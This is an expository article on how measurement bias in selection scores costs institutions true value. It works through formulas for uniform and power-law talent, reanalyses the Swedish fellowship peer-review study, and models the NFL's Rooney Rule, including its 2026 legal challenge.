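# Measurement Bias in Selection: How Much True Value a Biased Ranking Loses, and Which Rules Recover It

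## Scores, true value and measurement bias

Measurement bias in selection is a systematic error that gives equally good candidates from different groups different scores. Employers, universities and funding bodies, and the software they use, mostly score every candidate, rank them by score, and take as many from the top as there are places. If the scores understate what members of one group would contribute, the institution rejects some better candidates and takes weaker ones instead. This harms both the rejected candidates and the institution, and there is a body of mathematical work on the institution's loss. Most of it builds on a model that Kleinberg and Raghavan introduced in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018) to study when a hiring committee that undervalues some applicants would do better if required to interview at least one of them.

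### Ten candidates for four places

A candidate's *latent utility*, or true value, is what the candidate would contribute if selected, such as future sales or research that other people build on. The selector does not see latent utility, and instead ranks candidates by an *observed score*, which is an estimate of it. These terms follow *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020), though that paper uses "observed utility" for the score.

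In the invented pool below, ten candidates compete for four places, so the *selection rate* s, the share of the pool selected, is 0.4. Four candidates belong to the *affected group*, whose scores understate their true value. This group's share of the pool, b, is also 0.4, and the remaining share is a = 1 − b = 0.6. Affected candidates score three quarters of their true value, and everyone else's score equals their true value. Both groups have an average true value of 68.

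| Candidate | Group | True value | Observed score | Belongs in the best four | Selector takes | Score under a 17-point deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | affected | 96 | 72 | yes | yes | 79 |
| 2 | other | 92 | 92 | yes | yes | 92 |
| 3 | affected | 88 | 66 | yes | no | 71 |
| 4 | other | 84 | 84 | yes | yes | 84 |
| 5 | other | 68 | 68 | no | yes | 68 |
| 6 | other | 62 | 62 | no | no | 62 |
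| 7 | other | 54 | 54 | no | no | 54 |
| 8 | affected | 52 | 39 | no | no | 35 |
| 9 | other | 48 | 48 | no | no | 48 |
| 10 | affected | 36 | 27 | no | no | 19 |

An *unconstrained selector*, one who takes the highest observed scores whatever the group, picks candidates 2, 4, 1 and 5. Together they are worth 340. The best possible four are worth 360. The *utility ratio* is the first total divided by the second, here 0.944, and the utility loss is what is missing from 1, here 5.6 per cent. In symbols, with w for latent utility, S for the actual selection and S* for the best one:

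$$\text{utility ratio} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}{\sum_{i \in S^*} w_i}$$

The whole loss comes from selecting candidate 5 instead of candidate 3. Candidate 1 also scored far too low, but 72 was still enough to get in, so no value was lost there. Bias loses value only when it changes who is selected. If affected candidates had scored 80 per cent of their true value instead of 75, candidate 3 would have scored 70.4 and beaten candidate 5, and the selector would have had the best four.

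For random pools, Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, define the utility ratio as the average of this fraction over many draws of the candidates' true values. In one of their examples, two candidates worth 1 and 0.1 compete for one place. If bias cuts the better candidate's score below 0.1, the selector gets a tenth of the value it could have had.

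The ratio does not depend on the unit of value, such as euros or cents for sales, but it does depend on where zero lies. Adding 100 to every true value in the table, while keeping the same four people, raises the ratio from 0.944 to 0.974. Citations and revenue have a natural zero, but exam marks don't obviously have one, so a percentage loss computed from marks is somewhat suspect.

### Why two groups' scores can differ

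The affected group in the table has an average observed score of 51, against 68 for everyone else. The table was constructed so that measurement bias causes this difference, but a selector who sees only the scores cannot know that. Suppose instead that the scores were accurate and candidate 3 really was worth 66. The groups would then differ by a *real gap*, a difference in latent utility itself. The selector's four would be the best four, the utility ratio would be 1, and a rule that selected candidate 3 in place of candidate 5 would lose two points of value. The same rule helps when the difference comes from measurement bias and hurts when it is real, although the scores and ranking are identical in both cases. Most of the argument over group-aware selection depends on which case holds, and determining that takes evidence from outside the ranking.

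A gap in scores is real to the extent that it reflects a difference in what candidates would contribute, even if that difference arose unfairly. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of test preparation. If coaching raises an admission score without improving later work at university, measurement bias disadvantages students who could not afford it. If good schooling improves both the score and the later work, part of the gap between well-schooled and badly schooled applicants is real. Scores on a single exam can easily reflect both coaching and schooling.

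Scores can also be right on average for both groups but vary more around the true value for one of them. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models this case. The unequal noise changes who ranks at the top.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, splits a judge's error into bias, which stays with the judge, and noise, which varies from one judgment to the next. Averaging over more judges removes noise, but it removes bias only to the extent that the judges' biases differ. A larger panel of judges with similar biases therefore gives more consistent scores that are still wrong in the same direction. In his model, if twelve judges have such similar training that their biases correlate at 0.9, averaging their scores cuts the noise to 0.29 of one judge's but removes only about as much bias as averaging 1.1 independent judges would.

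### Scaling and fixed deductions

The standard model of measurement bias multiplies. A candidate from the affected group with true value w gets the score βw, and everyone else gets w. The *bias factor* β lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means no bias; the table uses 0.75. (Kleinberg and Raghavan divide by a number above 1 instead, so their 4/3 is the same bias as 0.75 here.)

An alternative model of bias subtracts the same d points from every affected candidate. The last column of the table applies a deduction of 17, the average that scaling takes from this group. Candidate 3 now scores 71 and is selected, which gives the selector the best four. The loss falls from 5.6 per cent to zero, although the average understatement is the same. Scaling takes more points from strong candidates than from weak ones: 24 from candidate 1, but only 9 from candidate 10. In a selective competition, the strong candidates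 are the ones near the cutoff. With a fixed deduction, much of the total reduction falls on candidates who had no chance of selection anyway.

Both forms of bias keep the order within a group. Candidates 1, 3, 8 and 10 appear in that order in true value and in both columns of scores. Any bias that always gives a better member of the group a higher score also keeps this order, and Mehrotra and colleagues extend part of their analysis to biases of that kind. But both forms can reverse the order between groups. Under scaling, an affected candidate worth w ranks below every unaffected candidate worth more than βw, so the ranking reverses the true order whenever the unaffected candidate's value lies between βw and w. For candidate 3 that range is 66 to 88, which includes candidates 4 and 5. With a 17-point deduction the range starts at 71, which excludes candidate 5.

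Bias of this kind obscures how many people to take from each group but preserves the order within each group. A selector who knew that two of the four places should go to the affected group could therefore fill them correctly by taking that group's top two by biased score. This doesn't work reliably when scores are noisy, because noise can also change the order within a group.

Multiplicative and subtractive bias are closely related, because taking logarithms turns a scaling by β into a fixed deduction without changing any ranking. Arbuzov's model adds a constant to the log-odds of a candidate's success, which is the same as multiplying the odds. So the empirical question is on which scale of true value the shortfall stays constant.

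Kleinberg and Raghavan had a mathematical reason to prefer scaling. They assume that true value follows a power law, a distribution in which a few people produce a very large share of the total, as with citations or record sales. In a large enough pool, any fixed deduction is trivial compared with the gaps between the leading candidates. A bias that grew faster than in proportion to value would shut the affected group out of the top almost completely. With scaling, where the bias is proportional to value, the outcome depends on the model's parameters. This is a good reason to study scaling, but it is not evidence that real evaluators behave that way.

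### The Swedish fellowship reviews

Kleinberg and Raghavan call scaling "a reasonable approximation to empirical data from human-subject studies" and cite one study as evidence, Wennerås and Wold's *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997). That study analyzed the Swedish Medical Research Council's 1995 postdoctoral fellowships. The council had refused to release its reviewers' scores, and Wennerås and Wold got them through an appeal court.

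Sixty-two men and 52 women applied for 20 fellowships, which went to 16 men and four women. Five reviewers rated each applicant from 0 to 4 on scientific competence, the relevance of the proposal and the quality of its methods. The council multiplied each reviewer's three ratings and averaged the products. Women scored between 5 and 10 per cent lower than men on each rating. Multiplication compounded these differences, so women's final scores averaged 13.8, 19 per cent below the men's average of 17.0.

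That gap alone could reflect weaker applications, so Wennerås and Wold measured each applicant's output in six ways. Their most informative measure was "total impact", the sum of the impact factors of the journals that had published the applicant's papers. A journal's impact factor is roughly how often its average paper is cited in a year. They then regressed competence scores on output, sex, field, education, university, committee and several other factors. At equal total impact, women scored 0.21 points lower than men. A woman needed 64 more impact points than a man to get the same competence score (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 93). Personal affiliation with a committee member added about as much to an applicant's score as being male did.

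The study's best-known figure, that a woman had to be about two and a half times as productive as a man, comes from comparing her with the average applicant, who had 40 impact points. To match him she would need 40 plus 64, or 104, which is 2.6 times as many. By the same regression, she would need 74 points to match a man with 10, more than seven times as many, and 164 to match a man with 100, well under twice as many. The regression describes a fixed deduction of 64 impact points, whereas under scaling the multiple would be the same for everyone.

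Mehrotra and colleagues nevertheless read the study as showing that women's scores "were systematically scaled down". The competence scores alone could support that reading, because the regression puts a woman's score at 91 per cent of an equally productive man's if both have no impact points, and at 92 per cent if both have 100. In terms of output, however, the reviewers treated a woman with 100 impact points like a man with 36, and a woman with 128 like a man with 64. Those would be bias factors of 0.36 and 0.5, so no single β fits. The study doesn't establish the fixed deduction either, because its regression assumed a straight-line relation with the same slope for both sexes, which makes the gap constant.

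The study is decent evidence that one council's reviewers in one year gave women lower scores than men with similar publication records. It can't be used to estimate how much value the council lost, because publication record is a proxy for latent utility and the study didn't compare the later work of applicants who won fellowships with that of applicants who didn't.

It is also unclear how far the finding generalizes. In later applications to the Swedish medical research council, women scored about 10 per cent above comparable men, while ties to a reviewer still helped applicants. Holst and Hägg (2017), in *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position*, updated the 1997 investigation at the Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university, and reported a bias in favour of European men. The Research on Research Institute's *New RoRI study finds no gender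 differences in funding rates* reports no clear evidence of systemic differences in success between women and men across more than 70,000 applications to eight funders.

Equal success rates do not rule out bias either. In *We found no gender differences in research funding rates*, Traag, the study's lead author, points out that if universities hold women to a higher bar when hiring, the women who go on to apply for grants should be better than the men on average, and equal success rates could then conceal a second bias. A gap in success rates also does not prove bias. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* finds a small, consistent gap between the sexes in a scheme whose reviewers do not know who the applicants are.

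### Exams, citations and algorithms

Larger datasets allow a more direct test of the shape of the bias, but only under a strong assumption. Celis, Kumar and colleagues used the scores of 384,977 students in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and researchers' citation counts from a corpus of some 47 million papers. They assumed that the advantaged group's distribution was the true one for everybody, then tested how closely various models of bias could transform it into the other group's distribution. Their measure of misfit runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. A model that both scales and shifts the values came within 0.08 for men's and women's citations, and within 0.14 for the exam scores of students from different official birth categories.

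These are respectable fits, but the exercise assumes there is no real gap in true value, so a good fit cannot show that the gap in scores is bias. It also does not separate scaling from deduction very well. The fitted model contains both, and the authors note that when scores roughly follow a bell curve, scaling mostly shifts the curve. The choice between them matters more for citations, where a few people are far ahead of everyone else.

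Kleinberg and Raghavan wrote about implicit bias, meaning evaluators' unconscious attitudes, but the algebra does not depend on such attitudes. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi note that their results hold whenever scores are systematically biased against a group, and the evaluator can be an exam or an algorithm as well as a committee. An exam in a candidate's second language can understate what the candidate knows. An admissions officer may not know what a high grade from an unfamiliar college is worth. A hiring program trained on past decisions can reproduce the errors of the managers who made them, even after those managers have left.

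## How much true value a biased ranking loses

The selector in the ten-candidate example lost 5.6 per cent because one good candidate scored just below the cutoff. With ten other candidates and the same bias, it could easily have lost nothing. In a large pool these chance differences average out, and the loss depends on the bias factor β, the affected group's share b, the selection rate s and the distribution of true value. The distribution has a large effect on the loss, but for most jobs nobody knows it well.

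In their paper on ranking, Celis and colleagues worked out the case in which true values are uniform (spread evenly) between 0 and 1. The bias is pure scaling, and both groups have the same distribution of true values, so there is no real gap between them. The derivation below follows their proof but assumes a pool large enough for fixed shares to replace random counts.

### Evenly spread talent

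In this example, 1,000 people compete for 500 places, half of them are affected by the bias, and β = 0.5. The best possible selection is everyone worth more than 0.5, or in general more than 1 − s. These 500 people, 250 from each group, are worth 0.75 on average and 375 in total.

The biased selector fills places from the top of the ranking. Affected candidates' scores run only from 0 to 0.5, so every unaffected candidate worth more than 0.5 outranks all of them. There are 250 such unaffected candidates, or in general a share a(1 − β) of the pool. If they were enough to fill every place, the affected group would get none.

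At this point, 250 unaffected and 500 affected candidates are competing for the remaining 250 places. Scores in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so neither group has an advantage and each candidate has a one-in-three chance. In total, the selector chooses 333 unaffected candidates and 167 affected ones.

The lowest successful score is 1/3, which corresponds to a true value of 1/3 for an unaffected candidate and 2/3 for an affected one. Compared with the best selection, 83 affected candidates with true values between 1/2 and 2/3 lose their places to 83 unaffected candidates with true values between 1/3 and 1/2. Each exchange reduces total true value by 1/6 on average, so the total loss is about 13.9 out of 375, or 3.7 per cent. *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (Kumar and Vishnoi, 2025) gives the same cutoff for equal groups, but there it applies to the more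 popular of two competing institutions.

The general formula comes from the same steps. Write g for the difference between the two groups' cutoffs in true value:

$$g = \frac{(1-s)(1-\beta)}{a\beta + b}$$

The exchanges involve a share abg of the pool, and each costs g/2 on average. Multiplying these gives the value lost per member of the pool, abg²/2. The best selection is worth [1 − (1 − s)²]/2 per member. Dividing the loss by that total gives, when s is greater than a(1 − β),

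$$\text{loss} = \frac{(1-s)^2\,ab\,(1-\beta)^2}{(a\beta+b)^2\,[1-(1-s)^2]}$$

When s is at most a(1 − β), the selector takes nobody from the affected group and the calculation is simpler. It fills its places with the top s/a of the unaffected group, who average 1 − s/(2a). The best selection would be the top s of everybody, who average 1 − s/2. So

$$\text{loss} = \frac{s\,b}{a\,(2-s)}$$

β has dropped out of this formula, because once a group has no places, stronger bias against it changes nothing.

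Celis and colleagues state their result for pools in which each group has at least as many members as there are places. The cutoff argument does not need that condition, so the formulas also cover small groups. For equal groups with half the pool selected, the loss reduces to (1 − β)²/[3(1 + β)²]. (One line of the published proof adds this term where it should subtract it, which would make the biased selection better than the best one.)

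### Strength of the bias and size of the group

With equal groups and half the pool selected, a selector loses only 0.4 per cent of the true value when the bias factor is 0.8. The loss rises to 3.7 per cent at a factor of 0.5, and approaches one third as the factor approaches 0.

Slight bias loses so little value because the loss depends on the square of g. A slight bias causes few exchanges, and the people exchanged are nearly equal in value. Halving the gap between the cutoffs halves both the number of wrong exchanges and the average loss from each, so the total loss falls to a quarter. If an evaluator marks one group down by a tenth at this selection rate, the institution loses less than a thousandth of the available value, which would be hard to detect in any record of later performance.

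With β fixed at 0.5 and s at 0.3, the loss rises and then falls as the affected group's share of the pool grows. The loss is 4.4 per cent when the group is 20 per cent of the pool, peaks at 11.8 per cent when the group is 40 per cent, and falls to 4.7 per cent when the group is 80 per cent.

Up to the peak in loss, there are enough unaffected candidates worth more than 0.5 to fill every place. No affected candidates get in, so the selector misses more good people as the affected group grows. Past the peak, high-scoring unaffected candidates run short and affected ones start to get in. There are also fewer unaffected candidates left who could wrongly take a place. If everyone belongs to the affected group, every score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays correct and the loss is zero. Bias against everyone may still matter if the selector compares scores with a fixed standard instead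 of taking the top of the list.

The group size at which the loss peaks depends on how much of the pool is selected, so it is not always 40 per cent. If β is still 0.5 but the selector takes more than a third of the pool, the loss is greatest when the affected group makes up one third. Stricter selection moves the peak towards larger groups, sometimes much larger ones.

### Selection rate

For two groups of equal size, the formulas give the losses below. An asterisk marks cases where the selector takes nobody from the affected group.

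| Bias factor β | s = 0.02 | s = 0.10 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.50 | s = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0%* | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.0%* | 5.3%* | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.0%* | 5.3%* | 14.3%* | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.0%* | 5.3%* | 14.3%* | 12.0% | 1.5% |
| limit of 0 | 1.0%* | 5.3%* | 14.3%* | 33.3%* | 4.2% |

In the row for β = 0.5, the loss rises to 14.3 per cent and then falls as the selection rate increases. A selector who takes most of the pool takes most of the good affected candidates too, even with their scores halved. A very selective institution also loses little, even when it excludes the affected group entirely. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that when places are few, the best candidates in every sizeable group have true values near 1, so a selector who draws on only one group still gets close to the maximum. The loss is greatest at a selection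 rate of a(1 − β), the highest rate at which no one from the affected group is selected.

Mehrotra and colleagues report that most undergraduate programmes in the United States admit between 40 and 80 per cent of applicants, and even the most selective admit more than 5 per cent. With equal groups and β = 0.5, a college in the model loses 6.3 per cent of true value if it admits 40 per cent of applicants, 0.5 per cent if it admits 80 per cent, and 2.6 per cent if it admits 5 per cent.

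The reassuring figures for very selective institutions depend on the unaffected group being large compared with the number of places. Suppose an institution takes 2 per cent of a pool in which only 4 per cent of candidates escape the bias, perhaps because only they attended schools its evaluators know. With β = 0.5, it selects only the better half of the unaffected group. Their true value averages 0.75, compared with 0.99 for the best 2 per cent of the whole pool, so the loss is 24 per cent.

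Mehrotra and colleagues prove that an unconstrained selector's utility ratio never falls below the average true value divided by the highest possible one. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, that bound is a half, so the loss is at most a half. The loss comes close to this limit only when bias is extreme and the unaffected group is tiny, with just enough members to fill the places. If the worst candidate were worth half as much as the best, with the rest spread evenly between them, the loss would be at most a quarter. If true value has no maximum, this argument sets no limit on the loss.

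### When a few people carry much of the value

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that true values follow a power law. Values start at 1 and have no maximum, and the chance that a candidate is worth more than t is t to the power −θ. The number θ is the *tail exponent*, which Kleinberg and Raghavan write as 1 + δ. It must exceed 1 for the average value to be finite. With θ = 2, one candidate in 100 is worth more than 10 and one in 10,000 is worth more than 100. When θ is smaller, the top few candidates account for a larger share of the total value.

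Two properties of the power law make the loss easy to calculate. First, the average value above any cutoff is θ/(θ − 1) times the cutoff, or twice the cutoff when θ = 2. Second, raising the cutoff by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the people above it, wherever the cutoff started.

The minimum true value needed for selection is 1/β times as high for affected candidates as for unaffected ones. An affected candidate's chance of selection is therefore β^θ times an unaffected candidate's, by the second property. The affected candidates who are selected are worth 1/β times as much on average as the unaffected ones selected, by the first property. With θ = 2, β = 0.5 and groups of equal size, affected candidates have a quarter of the others' chance and get 20 per cent of the places, but those selected are worth twice as much on average as the unaffected candidates selected.

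Relative to the unaffected group's cutoff, the selected people's total value is therefore proportional to a + bβ^(θ−1), and their number to a + bβ^θ. The best selection has to fill the same number of places, which fixes its cutoff. Comparing the two totals gives

$$\text{utility ratio} = \frac{a+b\beta^{\theta-1}}{(a+b\beta^{\theta})^{(\theta-1)/\theta}}$$

For two groups of equal size and θ = 2, a biased ranking loses 5.1 per cent of the true value at β = 0.5, 14.3 per cent at β = 0.25, and 29 per cent when it excludes one group entirely.

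The selection rate s does not appear in the formula because a power law has the same shape above any cutoff. A selector who takes one candidate in 1,000 therefore loses the same proportion of true value as one who takes one in ten. This holds while s is at most a + bβ^θ, which is 0.625 for equal groups with θ = 2 and β = 0.5. Above that rate, the selector has taken every unaffected candidate and must fill the remaining places from the affected group.

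If a biased ranking excludes the affected group entirely, the loss is 1 − a^(1/θ), provided the unaffected group can fill the places. Kleinberg and Raghavan find the same pattern when there is a single winner. In a large pool, the best of half the candidates is worth on average 0.5^(1/θ) times as much as the best of all the candidates, or 71 per cent as much when θ = 2.

Over most of the usual range, changing the tail exponent moves the loss from moderate bias and the loss from total exclusion in opposite directions. In the table below, the groups are equal, and the second column gives the top 1 per cent's share of the pool's total value.

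| Tail exponent θ | Value held by the top 1% | Affected group's share of places at β = 0.5 | Loss at β = 0.5 | Loss under total exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46% | 30% | 1.2% | 43.9% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 26% | 2.8% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 5.1% | 29.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 11% | 8.3% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 3% | 3% | 9.8% | 12.9% |

When θ is close to 1, the leading candidates are so far apart that halving someone's score often leaves their rank unchanged. Kleinberg and Raghavan make this point about the smallest exponents. A writer who would sell ten times as many books as the next one still ranks first after the cut. But exclusion removes even these candidates, each of whom is worth a great deal. With a larger θ, candidates are closer together, so the same bias pushes far more of them below the cutoff, but each loss is smaller.

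So heavy tails increase the true value lost by ignoring a group altogether, but they reduce the loss from a moderate, proportional markdown. Kleinberg and Raghavan say that empirical work finds exponents only a little above 1 in many creative professions. If so, the upper rows of the table apply to those professions.

### How much selective institutions lose

The Indian Institutes of Technology admitted 9,627 of the 468,280 candidates who took their entrance exam in 2011, or about 2 per cent, according to figures that Celis and colleagues cite. Suppose an institution with this selection rate shuts out half of its pool completely.

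Suppose a biased ranking excludes half the pool and selects 2 per cent of the whole pool. It then takes the top 4 per cent of the remaining half. If true value is uniform between 0 and 1, the people selected average 0.98 and the best 2 per cent of the whole pool average 0.99, so the loss is about 1 per cent. If true value follows a power law with θ = 2, these averages are 10 and 14.1, and the loss is 29 per cent, although the bias, group sizes and selection rate are the same.

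The difference comes from how quickly value falls as a selector goes further down the list. With a uniform distribution, a candidate at the top 4% cutoff is almost as good as one at the top 2% cutoff, because nobody can be worth more than 1. With a power law, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 5, and the average value of the people above it falls by the same proportion. An institution that wants rare, very large contributions therefore has few substitutes for the people it overlooks.

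Whether power-law or uniform talent produces the larger loss depends on the selection rate. With equal groups and β = 0.5, the loss under power-law talent with θ = 2 stays at 5.1 per cent, while the loss under uniform talent varies with the selection rate. The uniform loss is larger when the institution selects between about 10 and 44 per cent of the pool. The power-law loss is larger for highly selective institutions and slightly larger for fairly unselective ones.

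Kleinberg and Raghavan consider bounded distributions appropriate where there is an absolute limit on what one employee can do. A bus driver can at most drive safely and on time, while a songwriter's next song may sell a hundred copies or ten million. They also point out that the uniform distribution describes candidates by their percentile in the population. It therefore applies to any selector who cares only about percentiles, whatever the underlying continuous distribution. A university could then lose 1 per cent if it measures its graduates by class rank, but 29 per cent if it measures them by citations. Before quoting a loss for a real institution, one would have to justify the choice of measure on grounds outside the theory.

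### From the model to real rankings

These percentages all come from a model that assumes that every affected candidate's score is the same fraction of their true value and that both groups have the same distribution of true value. They are not estimates of what any employer or university has lost. If the gap in scores reflected a real difference in true value, the unconstrained ranking would lose nothing.

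Celis and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution with more realistic ones in simulations. They drew 1,000 candidates at a time from distributions fitted to Indian entrance-exam scores and to researchers' citation counts, imposed bias factors of 0.5 and 0.25, and ranked the top 100. The biased rankings again fell clearly short of the best ones. This is good evidence that the loss does not depend on assuming a uniform distribution. The simulations don't measure how strong bias really is, because the researchers chose the bias factors themselves.

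Losses also vary widely around the average when talent follows a power law. With θ at or below 2, the variance is infinite, and one exceptional person can determine the value of a whole year's intake. An institution may overlook a group for years with little visible loss and then reject somebody worth more than everyone it admitted. A small institution's past results are therefore weak evidence about its expected loss.

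Noise is probably the most important omission. Arbuzov shows its effect near a fixed cutoff when bias acts as a deduction. If the deduction is 10 points, an affected candidate needs an unbiased score 10 points above an unaffected candidate's to get in. When scores are noisy, affected candidates who reach the cutoff have had more luck on average, so their true value is less than 10 points higher. The average difference is 10 points multiplied by the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from true value. Arbuzov uses an illustrative reliability of 0.34 for one peer reviewer, which would leave a difference of 3.4 points.

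When scores are noisy, each wrong exchange loses the selector less true value than the noise-free formulas imply, so those formulas probably overstate what an institution would gain by removing the bias. The institution also loses value to the noise itself, and would still lose it if its evaluators were unbiased.

### Exclusion at almost no cost to the selector

The selector's loss is a poor measure of what happens to the affected group. Suppose that 50,000 people, half of them affected, apply for 1,000 places, true value is uniform between 0 and 1, and β = 0.96. The best affected candidate, worth 1, scores 0.96 after the 4 per cent markdown. About 1,000 unaffected candidates score higher and fill every place, so some 500 affected candidates who belong among the best 1,000 are rejected. Yet the people admitted are worth, on average, only 1 per cent less than the best 1,000.

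Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when true value has a maximum, even a small bias that keeps a group's scores below it will shut the group out of a fixed number of top places as the pool grows. In the uniform model, the selector's loss shrinks towards zero at the same time. An institution that checked only the quality of those it admitted would see nearly perfect results and have little reason to look for bias.

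The same markdown has a much smaller effect when talent follows a power law. With θ = 2 and β = 0.96, the affected group gets 48 per cent of the places at any realistic selection rate, and the selector loses about 0.02 per cent of the true value. Exclusion on that scale would take a much stronger bias and cause a much larger loss. At β = 0.1, the group gets 1 per cent of the places and the selector loses 23 per cent. How far an institution's self-interest protects a group from bias therefore depends on the distribution of talent. The protection is weakest where many candidates are almost equally good, because the selector can replace the people it rejects with little loss of value.

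## The Rooney Rule: reserving one place

An institution that suspects its committee of shutting out a group can require every shortlist to include at least one member of that group. The best-known example is the Rooney Rule in American football's National Football League (NFL). The league adopted the rule in 2002 (some accounts say 2003) because it had very few African American head coaches. A team looking for a head coach had to interview at least one minority candidate but could hire anyone. The rule is named after Dan Rooney, the Pittsburgh Steelers owner who led the league's diversity committee.

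Companies later copied the idea. Kleinberg and Raghavan list Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Pinterest among those that began to require interviewing at least one woman or member of an underrepresented minority. President Obama urged technology firms to do the same for executive posts in 2015, and a review led by his former attorney general, Eric Holder, recommended the rule to Uber in 2017.

Supporters argue that bias keeps good candidates off shortlists and that the rule partly offsets it. Critics reply that an all-majority shortlist may contain the strongest candidates, especially if few people from other groups apply. Kleinberg and Raghavan addressed this dispute by calculating whether the rule raises or lowers the shortlist's expected true value.

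### The rule in 2026

The NFL has expanded its rule several times. Before the 2020 changes, minority candidates had filled only three of the previous 20 head-coaching vacancies, according to *NFL instituting changes to Rooney Rule*. In 2022 the league extended the rule to women and required each team to employ a woman or a person of colour as an offensive assistant coach, according to Sports Illustrated's *NFL Expands Rooney Rule to Include Women* (2022). ESG Dive summarizes the current version as requiring teams to interview at least two outside candidates who are women or people of colour for any head coach, general manager or coordinator post.

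The rule now faces a legal challenge from Florida. In March 2026 the state's attorney general, Uthmeier, told the NFL to confirm by 1 May that it would stop applying the rule there or face possible legal action (Parsons Behle, *The National Football League Will Continue Enforcing the Rooney Rule*). The league answered that the rule is lawful because it doesn't limit how many candidates a team may consider. On 13 May Uthmeier issued a subpoena (Maaddi 2026, *Florida attorney general issues investigative subpoena to the NFL*). In the accompanying letter, Uthmeier (2026) argued that the rule's purpose is to make teams consider race, and quoted the league's earlier statement that it "aims to increase the number of minorities hired". The league had by then removed that wording from its website. It also told Uthmeier that it had ended the offensive-assistant requirement, which had reserved a job,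 not just an interview.

The interview requirements were still in force on 1 December, according to VAVEL's *How NFL Teams Earn Extra Third Round Draft Picks Under Rooney Rule* (2026). Companies with similar policies face pressure too. In September, Starbucks agreed to pay Florida $1 million and to give up race- and sex-based goals, quotas and preferences in employment, according to Price and Taylor's *Starbucks resolves Florida DEI lawsuit with blockbuster agreement* (2026). The settlement does not decide whether interview requirements are lawful.

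The league's defence depends on teams being able to add an interview, so that nobody loses one and the rule takes only a few hours of a team's time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model fixes the length of the shortlist, so a reserved place can displace another candidate.

### Who leaves the shortlist

In the model, a committee picks k finalists from a large pool with r affected candidates for each unaffected one. This ratio equals b/a in terms of the group shares, so r = 1 means equal groups and r = 0.25 means the affected group is a fifth of the pool. As in section 2's power-law case, there is no real gap between the groups and the bias is pure scaling. The value of the shortlist is the sum of the finalists' true values.

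The institution must decide whether to adopt the rule before it sees any applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to delegation, because the institution cannot judge candidates itself and so restricts the choices of a committee whose judgment is distorted.

The rule changes nothing if an affected candidate makes the shortlist without it. It would have recovered no value in the ten-candidate pool of the first section, because candidate 1 made the shortlist despite the bias.

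If all k finalists are unaffected, the committee must replace the lowest-ranked one, worth y, with the highest-ranked affected candidate, worth x. The committee ranked the finalist higher, so βx must be less than y. If β = 0.5 and y = 10, for example, x must be below 20. The exchange gains value if x is above 10 and loses value if x is below 10. An affected candidate worth more than 20 would have reached the shortlist without the rule. The rule therefore gains nothing from the most exceptional affected candidates, and whether it raises value on average depends on the average x among the affected candidates the committee turned down.

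### Total bias with two finalists

The calculation is much simpler if the committee ranks every unaffected candidate above every affected one. Without the rule, it picks the two best unaffected candidates, and with the rule it picks the best from each group. The rule therefore helps exactly when the best affected candidate is worth more, on average, than the second-best unaffected one.

The power-law properties from section 2 answer it. Values above any cutoff average θ/(θ − 1) times the cutoff. Taking the second-best unaffected candidate as the cutoff, that candidate is worth (θ − 1)/θ times the best, on average. The best affected candidate, from a pool r times as large, averages r^(1/θ) times the best unaffected one. The rule raises expected value if and only if r^(1/θ) exceeds (θ − 1)/θ, or

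$$r > \left(\frac{\theta-1}{\theta}\right)^{\theta}$$

At θ = 2 the threshold is 0.25, so one affected candidate for every four others is just enough to justify reserving a place. At θ = 1.1 it is 0.07, or one for every 14. As θ approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero, so reserving one of the two places is justified even for a very small group.

This looks impossible. If we split the unaffected candidates at random into two halves, each larger than the affected group, the best person in either half should be worth at least as much, on average, as the best affected candidate. Taking the best from each half therefore seems at least as good as following the rule.

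With 100 unaffected candidates, 30 affected ones and θ = 2, the best person in each half of the unaffected group (50 people) averages about 12.5. The rule keeps the better of these two, who is the best of all 100 and averages 17.7, so the one it displaces averages only 7.3. The second-best of all 100 would be a slightly better choice, averaging 8.9, but the best of the 30 affected candidates averages 9.7. The best of a small group can be worth more than the second-best of a large one because, in a heavy-tailed distribution, so much of the value is concentrated in the top person.

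### When the bias is partial

Most bias is weaker than this, and some affected candidates get through. Section 2 showed that an affected candidate reaches any high score β^θ times as often as an unaffected one. Near the top of the biased ranking there are therefore c = rβ^θ affected candidates for each unaffected one. Writing h for (θ − 1)/θ, Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition for two finalists is that the rule raises expected value in a large pool if and only if

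$$\frac{r^{1/\theta}\left[1-\left(\frac{c}{1+c}\right)^{h}\left(1+\frac{h}{1+c}\right)\right]}{h\,(1+c)^{-1-h}}>1$$

The left side is the average true value of the candidate the rule admits, divided by the average true value of the finalist that candidate replaces, with both averages taken over the pools in which the rule changes the shortlist. As β approaches 0, so does c, and the condition becomes the one for total bias. The formula is for large pools, but its error is only about 1 per cent with 50 unaffected candidates.

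Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the left side rises as the bias gets stronger. So for a given r and θ, there is at most one threshold value of β below which the rule helps and above which it hurts. Solving the condition numerically gives these thresholds.

| Tail exponent θ | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
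| 2 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.11 | never helps |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.08 | never helps |

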